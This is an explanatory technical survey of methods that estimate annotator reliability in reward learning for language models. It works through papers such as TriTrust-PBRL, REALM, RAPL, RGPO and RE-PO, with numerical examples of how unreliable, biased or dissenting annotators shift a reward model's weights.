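BoRaEM gives each item its own score, so it can't score an answer that nobody has compared. In TriTrust-PBRL, Hosseini and colleagues estimate the same kind of signed β together with a neural network that scores any behaviour. They call β "trust" and add it to PEBBLE, the algorithm that Daniels-Koch and Freedman used.

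With the reward fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to an annotator's β is

Σ (σ(βΔ) − y) · Δ,

where y is 1 if the annotator chose the first option and 0 otherwise. Labels that agree with the current scores push β up, and labels that oppose them push it down. For someone who answers at random, the average push is towards zero. Everything depends on the current scores being roughly right, since the same labels would push every β the other way if the scores were reversed.

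Hosseini and colleagues therefore control how training starts. All annotators start with equal trust, and the network's last layer starts at zero, so every reward gap is zero. The first update is then almost the same as in the standard model, and the majority determines its direction. Annotators who agree with that direction gain trust, which reinforces the majority's influence. If the network instead starts with large random gaps, the annotators who happen to agree with them gain trust first, whether or not they are the majority.

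They tested this with four simulated annotators whose β was 1, 0 or −1, repeating each test 200 times. The table shows how often the learned reward correlated above 0.5 with the true reward.

| Simulated annotators | Gaps start at zero | Large random gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

A second test covered all 66 possible mixtures of ten such annotators. The method recovered the correct sign in about 99% of runs when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. Results were near chance when the two groups were equal in size, and the method learned the reversed reward when reversed annotators were more numerous. The training loss does not indicate which group is larger in a dataset. A majority that shared a misconception would also lead the method to learn the reversed reward, even if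 no one was malicious.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained agents on four simulated control tasks: running, walking, opening a door and sweeping an object into a goal. Every annotator was simulated, and no two judged the same pair. On the sweeping task, with three reliable annotators and one who gave reversed answers, TriTrust-PBRL succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. The best of three alternatives succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL, and PEBBLE without trust had a success rate near zero. When the fourth annotator answered at random instead, every method learned something and the differences were smaller.

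A reversed annotator can be more useful than a random one. With 500 comparisons on the walking task, the average reward was 533 with two reliable annotators, two random and one reversed, but 263 when a random annotator replaced the reversed one. The difference disappeared by 3,000 comparisons. On the same task, training was slower with a learned q than with signed trust, and the final reward was lower (about 850 against 950).

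The simulations favour signed trust because each annotator has the same β on every pair. In a variation without an agent, one annotator reversed her choices only some of the time. The method gave her a trust near zero or slightly above it, which was reasonable because her labels contained little usable information. But an annotator whose labels are informative on some pairs can also get a trust near zero, as with the annotator who sees only length.

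### Expertise that varies with the question

*Improving Reward Learning by Estimating Annotator Expertise* (Czempin et al., 2025) lets β depend on the situation as well as the annotator. According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method learns β and a neural reward together from a fixed set of preferences. Daniels-Koch and Freedman had left open whether this could be done, since their experiments supplied the true β values.

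If β can vary with the situation, which for chatbot answers would be the prompt, the difficulty ambiguity returns. We can learn from the labels that a pharmacist's β is four times a layperson's on medical prompts, but not whether the answers to those prompts are hard for everyone to judge or close in quality. The ranking of answers within a prompt is the same either way, but the size of the reward gaps affects how strongly reinforcement learning favours the better answer on one prompt relative to another.

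Czempin and colleagues keep β at or above zero and assume in their main setting that no annotator is adversarial. This rules out the exact reversal of all signs, but a wrong reward can still fit the labels if most annotators agree with it. They also use a small set of trusted preferences to choose which training checkpoint to keep, so the method still needs some gold labels, even though it learns expertise from ordinary ones.

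### How accurately do the models recover expertise?

A model can rank answers well and still misjudge the annotators, and few experiments with preferences check both. Evidence from ordinary labels is more detailed. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tune language models to choose one of K fixed options and learn an expertise β for each annotator at the same time. The probability that an annotator gives label y is

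P(y) = β · P_model(y) + (1 − β)/K,

so an annotator either follows the model's prediction or guesses uniformly. β lies between 0 and 1.

The REALM experiments simulated three annotators on five question-answering tasks, who were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. The learned β values ranked the annotators correctly on every task. But the learned β should not equal the share of correct answers, because guesses are sometimes right. If the model is certain of the right answer, an annotator's accuracy is β + (1 − β)/K. The table compares the β implied by this formula with the β that REALM learned.

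| Task | Options | 90% correct: implied β | Learned β | 50% correct: implied β | Learned β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 |

The estimates are close on RiddleSense and OpenBookQA but not on the other tasks. One reason is a familiar ambiguity. Subtracting 1/K from both sides of the formula gives

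P(y) − 1/K = β(P_model(y) − 1/K),

so only the product of β and the model's confidence matters. A high β with a hesitant model fits the labels as well as a lower β with a confident one. This may explain the high values on ARC and PubMedQA, where even models trained on correct labels often failed.

Ghiasvand and colleagues regard tasks with two options as especially hard because following the model and guessing look most alike in them. With five options, an annotator torn between two plausible answers never picks the other three, but one who guesses often does. With only two options, both annotators produce the same mixture of labels. On PIQA, with one reliable annotator and two unreliable ones, the reliable annotator's learned β was only 0.28. A pairwise preference without ties always has two options, so this harder case applies to reward models.

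The PIQA results also show that a model's starting point can matter more than the majority of its labels. An annotator who is right only 10% of the time on two-option questions does worse than guessing and is in effect reversing the answers. Two such annotators and one reliable one produce mostly wrong labels. The largest model trained on these labels was right only 26% of the time without annotator information, but 76% of the time with REALM. The likelihood alone should have favoured the reversed answers, because they fit two of the three annotators. The pretrained language model probably already gave many of the right answers, and so agreed with the reliable annotator. Reward models also start from pretrained language models, but this helps only if their initial scores follow correctness more closely than they follow a surface feature such as length.

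Besides simulated labels, Ghiasvand and colleagues used labels from real crowdworkers who judged, for example, whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment and the mid-sized model, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy, while training that ignored who gave each label reached 84.7%. However, the researchers had selected the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least, so the differences in expertise were unusually large. On a dataset labelled by trained raters of similar quality, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other.

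### What gold labels cost

A few gold labels are enough to determine the sign of an annotator's β. On pairs with a reward gap of 2, an annotator with β = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time, and one with β = −1 does so 12% of the time. Taking the majority result over eleven such pairs would classify either annotator correctly about 99.9% of the time. Once one annotator's sign is known, the fitted model gives the signs of all the others.

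Measuring each annotator's reliability this way takes much more work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes an expert who inspects some of an annotator's labels to check whether the annotator is putting in the agreed effort, such as full commitment on 95% of the samples. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check requires the expert to examine a few hundred labels per annotator, which the paper considers infeasible.

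The choice of gold pairs matters as well as their number. Pairs with an obvious answer, like those used to screen workers for the age comparisons, catch people who click without looking but give little evidence of who can judge a close case. For chatbot answers, a gold pair that contrasts the right dose with gibberish would catch inattentive annotators but miss attentive ones who don't know the dose. Finding annotators who don't know the dose requires pairs in which the wrong answer is plausible, and someone with the relevant knowledge has to check each pair.

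## Does accounting for reliability make language reward models value accuracy more?

Gold labels are expensive, but developers often have cheaper evidence of a label's reliability. For example, an annotator may have spent ten seconds on a two-page answer, or compared answers about drug doses without any medical training. A developer can turn this evidence into a reliability score before training and use the score as a known β. Only the rewards then need to be estimated, which removes most of the ambiguities between reward, expertise and difficulty. However, errors in the scores carry over into the rewards.

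Without such hints, a separate reliability for every comparison can explain away any label, just as a separate difficulty can. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives every label its own q in the correctness-channel model. Maximizing the likelihood alone would set q to 1 for every label that agrees with the current rewards and to 0 for every label that contradicts them, in effect reversing the contradicting labels. The method therefore adds a penalty and relies on most comparisons being fully reliable, so that only a minority fails to fit. On a subject that few annotators can judge, the labels that fail to fit may be the correct ones.

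### The corrected fit

In the running example, a correct answer is worth 2 and a long one 0.5, but the standard model gives correctness a weight of only about 0.9 when half the annotators can't check it. If the developer knows which labels came from those annotators, they can set β = 0 for those labels on pairs that compare a correct, short answer with a wrong, long one, and keep β = 1 for everyone else's. The fit on these pairs then depends only on annotators who can check correctness. They choose the correct answer 82% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.5 between the two answers and brings the weight on correctness back to 2. On pairs where both answers are correct, every label keeps β = 1 because everyone can see length, so these pairs still give length a weight of 0.5.

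If the unreliable labels get a small positive β instead, the correction is incomplete. Let Δ be the fitted gap in favour of the correct answer. Training settles where the pulls from the two groups cancel:

(0.82 − σ(Δ)) + β(0.38 − σ(βΔ)) = 0.

With β = 0.25, the solution is Δ = 1.2, so the weight on correctness is 1.7. The model now predicts that annotators who can't check will choose the correct answer 57% of the time, but they choose it only 38% of the time. This difference shifts the reward towards the long answer. The table gives the fitted weight on correctness for other values of β.

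| β for annotators who cannot check | Half cannot check | 80% cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The same numbers apply when reliability varies between comparisons instead of people. If everyone can check half of the conflicting pairs and nobody can check the other half, setting β = 0 for the second half restores the weight of 2. This works because one reward function scores both halves, so the value it learns for correctness on checkable questions also applies to the rest. A real reward model would also have to tell a right dose from a wrong one, and if no annotator can check doses, it can't learn how from the reliable labels.

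### Reliability-aware preference learning

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan proposed this kind of correction for language models in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper. (This is a different Singhal from the one who studied length.) They attribute much of reward models' bias towards length and agreement with the user to annotators who can't judge the answers accurately. To correct for this, they adjust the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's feedback is likely to match their true preferences. A 2025 version, *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models*, appeared in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, and the method is known as RAPL.

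Hosseini and colleagues describe RAPL as estimating the reliability of individual judgements and weighting reward learning accordingly. According to Horter and colleagues, the 2024 work adjusts β to the difficulty of the annotation, which is either estimated from signals such as clicks and time spent or predicted by a model. Both methods can be used without knowing which answer is right. A very short reading time is a reason to doubt a label whichever answer the annotator chose, and a model may be able to predict that laypeople will struggle with a question about drug interactions even if it can't answer the question.

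Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan tested their adjustment in a setting where annotators were likely to give unreliable feedback. They found that the resulting preference models assigned more value to important characteristics, such as factuality, than existing methods did. This is the most direct evidence that accounting for reliability can make a reward model value accuracy more. The abstract gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and the method has the most to correct in a setting like this one.

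A higher value on factuality has to be compared with the value on other qualities, because lowering every β raises all the rewards together. In the running example, a successful correction would raise the weight on correctness relative to length from 1.8 back to about 4, while a ratio of 10 would be an overcorrection.

### Lowering β where a cognitive bias is likely

A score based on the situation lowers the weight of every label given in that situation, including labels from people who avoided the trap. Horter and colleagues object to this. Someone with statistical training may get the Linda problem right, and that label is especially useful because the question misleads most people. They therefore score the chosen answer. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and the label's β is

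β = σ(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k determines how sharply β falls around it. They used k = 30 and θ = 0.4 on the larger of their two datasets, so β is 0.95 at D = 0.3, 0.5 at D = 0.4 and 0.05 at D = 0.5. In effect, the formula keeps labels with scores below the threshold and almost deletes those above it. They set k to 100 on the smaller dataset, which makes the transition even sharper.

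Both datasets consist of multiple-choice questions designed to elicit cognitive biases. The smaller, BRU, has 205 questions on eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions on 29 biases after the researchers left out stereotyping. They reduced each question to two options, the correct or least biased answer and an answer the bias favours. They then simulated annotators instead of using human ones, marking the biased answer as better in three out of four labels.

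ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking supplied the bias scores for BRU. For CogBias, a much smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judged the two answers in both orders to reduce the effect of position. Horter and colleagues then trained a reward model on the labels, using each label's individual β value, and used that reward model to train a language model with reinforcement learning.

On CogBias, the final model chose the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the original model, before any of this training, and 1.8% for a model trained with β = 1 for every label. On BRU, the final model reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% for training with a fixed β. It beat the original model by 8.3 percentage points, but the test set had only 21 questions and this difference was not statistically significant. In a repeat of the CogBias experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 60.0%.

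The standard model predicts the collapse to 1.8%. If three in four labels favour the biased answer, its fitted reward is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards the higher-scoring answer until it produces that answer almost every time. Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 led to the same collapse, as expected, because a single β changes only the scale of the rewards. Random β values did not help either, because they reduce the influence of correct and biased labels equally.

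Horter and colleagues also checked whether the training had damaged the model's other abilities. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common human falsehoods, the final model scored 0.5 percentage points below the original, not a significant difference. This is reassuring about side effects, but TruthfulQA is also their closest test of general factual accuracy, and the score did not improve. The training did transfer somewhat to similar questions. The model trained on BRU correctly answered 44.3% of a sample of CogBias questions about anchoring, compared with 37.7% for the original model.

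### What the judge contributes

Each training question in this experiment has one label favouring the correct answer and three favouring the biased one, so we can work out when the method should succeed. Let βc be the value for the label favouring the correct answer, and βb the value for each of the other three. When the two answers have equal scores, the pull towards the correct answer is βc/2 and towards the biased answer 3βb/2. For that question alone, the correct answer ends up with the higher score only if βc is more than three times βb.

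This condition is easy to meet because the formula is steep. Bias scores of 0.48 for the correct answer and 0.52 for the biased one give β values of 0.083 and 0.027, which are just far enough apart to meet it. The judge only has to give the correct answer a slightly lower bias score, and the simulated human labels have little further influence because their proportions are the same for every question. Results with other proportions show the judge's role more clearly.

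| Labels for the correct and the biased answer | Correct choices, β = 1 | Correct choices, β from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 and 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 and 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With one label each way, the labels contain no information about which answer is correct, and training with β = 1 does no better than guessing. The model trained with the judge's scores still chose correctly 82.7% of the time, because only those scores distinguished the correct answer from the biased one in the training data. On a separate validation set, the judge itself identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. The experiment therefore mainly measures how well a reward model can learn a language model's judgments through uninformative or misleading labels.

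The same arithmetic explains why scoring only the situation did poorly in a comparison on BRU. Scoring the chosen answer alone led to 54.6% correct choices, scoring both the answer and the situation led to 50.2%, and scoring the situation alone led to 9.4%, about the same as training with β = 1. A score for the situation gives every label on a question the same β, so βc can never be three times βb and the biased majority always wins. Such scores are useful when a dataset also contains questions that annotators answer well, because they give those questions more influence. In this comparison, the biased answer had the same three-to-one majority on every question, so the result is not evidence against RAPL.

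Scoring the chosen answer can also make the reward model overweight correctness relative to the annotators' own values, which this experiment could not detect. In the running example, a judge who knows the facts would flag every choice of the wrong, long answer. Some of those choices came from annotators who could check, and some of the unflagged choices came from annotators who picked the correct answer without knowing it was correct. If half the annotators cannot check, setting β = 0.05 for flagged labels and 0.95 for the rest would give correctness a weight of about 4.6. This is about nine times the weight on length, although the annotators value correctness only four times as much as length.

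The weight overshoots because a β that depends on the choice no longer describes how the annotator chooses. If the gap is 2, and β is 1 when she picks the better answer and 0 when she picks the other, the formula gives the two choices probabilities of 88% and 50%, which add up to 138%. A score based on reading time or the subject of the question avoids this problem because it is the same whichever answer she picks.

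Developers who care only about accuracy might welcome its extra weight, but that weight is harder to justify if the aim is to learn what annotators value. The pharmacist who noticed the wrong dose but preferred the answer that urged the patient to ring a doctor gave a reliable label, but a judge could easily flag it as a mistake. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism in letting a language model determine the truth despite people's explicit feedback. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational. This defence is good for the Linda problem, which has a provable answer, but weaker for preferences between two pieces of medical advice.

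### When the reliability scores are wrong

The results for individual biases closely follow the quality of the scores. On the 21 CogBias types where the judge was more than 85% accurate, the method improved on training with β = 1 by more than 80 percentage points. On the four types where the judge was less than 55% accurate, it gained at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues point out that performance did not degrade further with these nearly random judges, but training with β = 1 had already reduced average accuracy to 1.8%, so it could hardly have fallen further.

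Even the judge's 82.2% accuracy depended on some gold labels. For each bias, the researchers used 20 annotated examples to check whether Mistral was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores if it was. That comes to 580 examples across 29 biases. They also used a validation set to choose k and θ. Ordinary preference data don't record which bias, if any, a question tends to trigger, so a developer would first have to sort the comparisons by type. A stronger judge may not need the correction, since ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking was 98.0% accurate on BRU and above 93% on each of BRU's eight biases.

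To test the effect of a worse judge, Horter and colleagues added random noise to the CogBias scores until the judge's accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. They measured the ratio of how much the β values favoured the correct label when the judge was right to how much they favoured the biased label when it was wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12, and because it stayed above 1, they conclude that the method is relatively insensitive to noise. However, they only recalculated the β values and did not train new models. A ratio above 1 also doesn't ensure that the correct answer wins when the biased answer has three times as many labels.

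Different errors have quite different effects in the running example. The table is for the case where half the annotators can't check and the scores apply to the conflicting pairs.

| Scores used as β | Fitted weight on correctness |
|---|---|
| 1 for those who can check, 0 for the others | 2.0 |
| The same, but a random fifth of the scores in each group are wrong | 1.5 |
| 0.5 for those who can check, 0 for the others | 3.5 |
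| 0.25 for those who can check, 1 for the others | 0.3 |

Random mistakes in the scores weaken the correction without undoing it, and they do more damage where knowledgeable annotators are rare. If 80% of annotators can't check whether an answer is correct and a fifth of the scores are wrong, the labels that count come equally from the two groups. The weight on correctness is then back to 0.9, which is still better than the 0.4 that the standard model would give.

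Scores that are too low for good annotators have the opposite effect and inflate the weight on correctness. People who can check choose the correct answer 82% of the time. With β = 0.5, the model needs a reward gap of 3 instead of 1.5 to fit that rate, which raises the weight on correctness from 2 to 3.5. A developer can avoid this by multiplying the loss by the reliability score instead of multiplying the reward gap. Halving the loss on these labels reduces their influence but leaves the weight at 2. However, this method corrects less when the low scores are deserved. If annotators who can't check get a score of 0.25, weighting the loss gives correctness a weight of 1.5, compared with 1.7 for scaling the gap.

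The scores could be higher for the wrong group, as in the last row of the table, if the judge has the same bias as the annotators. Yeh and colleagues scored each label by how many of eight reward models agreed with it, and a developer could use a count like this as a reliability score. But if the reward models all score confident answers higher, they will disagree with an annotator who rejected an answer because she noticed a confident mistake. Her label would then get a low β, and the labels of annotators who missed the mistake would get a high one.

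Another error arises when annotators with different knowledge share one β. Suppose the developer knows that the conflicting pairs are hard but not who can judge them, and gives every label on them the same β. When half the annotators can check, the correct answer wins 60% of these comparisons. A shared β of 0.26 would happen to give correctness its true weight of 2, but a β of 0.5 would give 1.3 and a β of 0.1 would give 4.5. When 80% can't check, the labels slightly favour the wrong answer, and lowering the shared β to 0.25 reduces the weight on correctness from 0.4 to about zero. A low β implies that annotators could barely act on their preferences, so the weak preference for the wrong answer is interpreted as a strong one unless other comparisons show that correctness matters.

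Scores can also miss a bias on pairs that look easy. Suppose annotators who can't check correctness believe that the longer of two answers has a 60% chance of being correct and the shorter one 40%. Since correctness is worth 2, this belief adds 0.4 to the apparent value of the longer answer. When both answers are correct, these annotators choose the longer one 71% of the time instead of 62%. If half the annotators hold this belief and the developer lowers β only on the conflicting pairs, the model gives length a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

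Modeling what annotators believe could correct this without discarding their labels. In the same example, an annotator who can't check sees a gap of −0.2c − l between the correct, short answer and the wrong, long one, where c is the value of correctness and l the value of length. If the developer knows her beliefs, her preference for the wrong answer is evidence that she values correctness, since she chose it partly because it seemed more likely to be right.

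*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* develops this approach in general terms. It formalises models of evaluators' beliefs and identifies when their feedback still leaves their values ambiguous. Because developers will rarely know those beliefs exactly, it also introduces a weaker requirement, "belief model covering", and tentatively proposes using the internal representations of adapted foundation models.

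## Does agreement among annotators show who is reliable?

When several people judge the same pair of answers, their agreement is evidence of how reliable they are, even without gold labels or knowledge of what the annotators believe. Someone who usually agrees with other careful annotators is probably careful too. A majority vote doesn't use this evidence because it counts every vote equally.

### Weighting votes by estimated accuracy

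In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published what is now the standard method for estimating observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. It assumes that every comparison has a true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has fixed error rates. These rates form a confusion matrix, with a row for each possible true label and a column for each label the annotator can give.

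| True label | Reports "first" | Reports "tie" | Reports "second" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer is better | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| Tie | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| Second answer is better | 5% | 45% | 50% |

An annotator who often reports ties may name the better answer only half the time, yet be ten times as likely to report "first" when the first answer is better as when the second is. When she does pick a side, her vote is stronger evidence than that of an annotator who never reports ties and is right 80% of the time, for whom the ratio is only four.

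Crowd-BT's q is a two-label confusion matrix with the same error rate for both labels. The main difference from Dawid and Skene's method is that Crowd-BT gets the probability of each true label from the answers' rewards. Dawid and Skene's method has no rewards and uses only the votes, so it needs several labels on each comparison.

Estimation alternates between the labels and the annotators, as in other uses of expectation-maximisation. Given the current matrices, the probability that a comparison's true label is t is proportional to

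(overall share of t) × (probability of each annotator's vote if t is true, multiplied together).

The method then recalculates each annotator's matrix from their votes. A comparison that the first answer has a 70% chance of winning counts as 0.7 of a comparison in the first row. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose two annotators are each right 90% of the time and three others are each right 60% of the time. Their errors are independent, there are no ties, and either answer is equally likely to be better. If the two accurate annotators choose one answer and the other three choose its rival, the odds in favour of the pair's choice are

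(0.9/0.1)² / (0.6/0.4)³ = 81 / 3.375 = 24,

which is a probability of 96%.

The method can estimate these accuracies from the votes. If it starts by treating the majority's choice as true, the accurate annotators appear to be right 86% of the time and the weak ones 68%. Those estimates already give the pair's choice a probability of 78%, and with plenty of comparisons, further rounds bring the estimates close to 90% and 60%. The weighted vote is then right on 93% of comparisons. A simple majority is right on 88%, compared with 90% for one accurate annotator alone.

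How often each pair of annotators agrees can show who is reliable. The two accurate annotators agree with each other 82% of the time, an accurate and a weak annotator agree 58%, and two weak annotators agree 52%. If most annotators are right more than half the time, only one set of accuracies produces these rates.

### RGPO

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, ICML 2026) applies this method to language models. Its framework, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), fits a three-by-three matrix for each annotator, uses the most probable label for each comparison, and drops comparisons where that label is a tie.

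RGPO then gives the remaining comparisons different weights in the training loss. Each annotator's reliability score is the average of the three diagonal entries in the matrix. Let P be the share of the total score held by the annotators who chose the first answer, leaving out anyone who voted for a tie. The comparison's consistency is 1 minus the entropy of this split:

s = 1 + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P).

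The value s is 1 if all annotators agree and 0 if the two sides have equal scores. The loss for the comparison is multiplied by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1). With the default λ = 1, the multiplier is 0.88 for a unanimous vote and 0.5 for an even split, so contested comparisons still have a good deal of influence.

The weight measures agreement, which can differ considerably from the probability that the label is right. In the example of two annotators against three, the two have reliability scores of 0.9 and the three have scores of 0.6, so each side totals 1.8. The comparison gets the lowest possible weight, although the two annotators' choice is 96% likely to be right. If only the three weaker annotators had voted, their agreement would give the comparison the highest weight, although their label would be 77% likely to be right.

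Huang and colleagues tested RGPO with two base models and three training methods, including DPO. One of their datasets was MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons. The table shows win rates against older versions of GPT-4 for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref. A language model was the judge, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

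| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| DPO without the labels annotators were unsure of | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| RGPO's weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| RGPO's labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Full RGPO | 38.3% | 46.6% |

RGPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score in all twelve comparisons across models, methods and datasets, and the Arena-Hard score in ten of them. Most of the gain in the table comes from the estimated labels, and using the weights alone gave almost no improvement.

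It is less clear that the gain comes from knowing who is reliable. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref's comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for an unweighted vote, so it trained on about a fifth fewer pairs. Dropping contested pairs might help regardless of how reliable the annotators are. Removing the labels that annotators were unsure of discarded only 4% of the labels, so it is not an equivalent test. A fairer test would use an unweighted vote to drop as many contested pairs as RGPO does.

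The second dataset, HelpSteer2, gives another reason for doubt. It doesn't record who gave each label, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were an annotator. They found systematic differences in scoring between positions, but a position need not correspond to one person. RGPO still improved on standard DPO with this dataset, by 3.0 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama model, so some of the benefit probably doesn't depend on identifying good annotators.

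### RE-PO

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, combine Crowd-BT's formula with language model training. Their method can use a single label per comparison because it checks each label against the language model's own scores as well as the annotator's record. Let Δ be the current gap in favour of the chosen answer and q the annotator's estimated reliability. The probability that the label is correct is

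w = qσ(Δ) / (qσ(Δ) + (1 − q)σ(−Δ)).

With q = 0.9, w is 0.90 when the two answers have equal scores, 0.55 when the rejected answer scores 2 points higher, and 0.06 when it scores 5 points higher. Training gives the recorded label a weight of w and the opposite label a weight of 1 − w. An annotator's q moves towards the average w of their labels in each batch.

Cao and colleagues describe this as flipping the direction of training for labels that are probably wrong. For DPO, however, the net push towards the recorded choice is w − σ(Δ), which is positive whenever q is above 0.5. If the recorded choice scores 5 points lower than the alternative and q = 0.9, the push is 0.05 instead of the 0.99 in standard DPO. The method therefore removes most of the label's effect but doesn't reverse it.

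On MultiPref, with a separate q for each of 227 annotators, RE-PO raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for a Llama model and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model. Cao and colleagues also used datasets based on UltraFeedback, which don't identify annotators, so they treated all the labels as coming from one person. Mistral's win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5%, a larger gain than on MultiPref. With only one q, this gain can't come from telling good annotators from bad ones. The gain was also smaller when q started at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9, with win rates of about 31%.

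Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates of q converge to the annotators' true reliability if the language model already predicts the true preferences with the right probabilities. In a check with added random errors, the estimates followed the true values closely. But they warn that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to incorrect labels.

### Do the scores allow for difficulty?

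Huang and colleagues say that RGPO's reliability scores account for difficulty, so an annotator who judged many ambiguous comparisons is not unfairly penalised. This is partly true. If the ambiguous comparisons are real ties, the errors on them fall in the tie row of the matrix, and because each row is a set of percentages, judging more ties doesn't lower the score. When votes are divided, the method also spreads probability more evenly across the possible labels, so a dissenting vote counts partly as correct.

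The claim fails when one answer is definitely better but the difference is hard to see. The confusion matrix uses one error rate for all comparisons with the same true label, whether the difference is obvious or subtle. Suppose two annotators are each right on 95% of easy comparisons and 60% of hard ones. One receives 80% easy comparisons and the other 20%. Even with every true label known, the method would estimate their accuracies at 88% and 67%. The annotator with the harder workload would look much less reliable, and her votes on easy comparisons would count for too little.

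Developers could reduce this problem by assigning comparisons at random, but they can't do that if they give the hard questions to experts, which is when a fair estimate matters most. Han and colleagues' tests showed the same weakness in a model without difficulty parameters.

### When most annotators share a misconception

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if people tend to make different mistakes. Suppose four laypeople share a false belief about medicine doses and each chooses the wrong answer on 80% of dose comparisons, while a pharmacist is right on 90%. The votes alone don't show which answers are correct, so they fit equally well with the laypeople being right 80% of the time and the pharmacist only 10%. A method that starts from the majority vote will estimate these wrong accuracies and count the pharmacist's choice as evidence for the other answer.

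Adding easier questions reveals which annotators are right on most questions, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose only a fifth of the comparisons concern doses, and on the rest the laypeople are right 80% of the time and the pharmacist 90%. If the estimated labels follow the laypeople's belief about doses, the laypeople's estimated accuracy is 80% and the pharmacist's is 74%. The pharmacist gets the lowest score even though she is the best judge of both kinds of question.

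*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) explicitly assumes that most users share an understanding of good behaviour, much as signed trust requires a reliable majority, and that their errors are independent. It uses a shortcut called the spectral meta-learner, which calculates how strongly each pair of users' votes vary together and derives each user's weight from the main pattern in those figures (the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix). In the example of two accurate annotators and three weak ones, each accurate annotator gets about 2.4 times the weight of a weak one, so the two can outvote the three.

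Chhan and colleagues simulated 300 crowds of 7 to 15 users whose error rates mostly lay between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points. The advantage grew when users differed more in reliability. All the users followed the same reward apart from random errors and small differences in how they weighted earlier and later moments, so the simulation doesn't test how the weighted vote performs when users share a misconception.

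With gold labels, a developer can recognise votes that are consistently wrong and reverse them. Li (2026) therefore argues in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* against discarding judges for low accuracy alone. In a test on RewardBench 2 with language models and reward models as judges, using all 174 gave better probability estimates than using the five most accurate (log loss of 0.006 versus 0.013). The laypeople in the example are right about most subjects but wrong about doses, so their votes would need a correction that varies with the topic. Li's approach allows this, but the gold labels would have to include enough questions about doses.

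### When dissenters want something different

Annotators who knew all the facts would still disagree on some comparisons, and a method that assumes one true label can treat a difference in values as an error. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. Hidden context includes the annotator's values, lapses of judgement and the criteria they were asked to apply.

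Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users would gain 1 point from essay advice and nothing from grant information, while the other 20% would gain 10 points from the grant information and nothing from the essay advice. The grant information is worth 2 points on average and the essay advice 0.8. But if everyone chooses what is better for them, the essay advice wins 80% of the comparisons, so the standard reward model scores it higher.

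Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general result: when annotators compare random pairs, the standard model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. The count depends on how many people prefer an answer but not on how much it matters to them.

Estimating reliability from agreement can make this worse. In the standard model, the 20% who want the grant information at least reduce the gap between the two answers' rewards. Dawid and Skene's method would treat their votes as errors, or even as evidence for the other answer, and give the essay advice a nearly 100% probability of being better. Huang and colleagues reply that their "true" preference is a statistical summary and isn't meant to impose a single objectively correct answer. RGPO also gives a comparison less weight when people disagree. But it still trains the model towards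 one side, and the dissenters' low reliability scores make the vote look more unanimous than it was.

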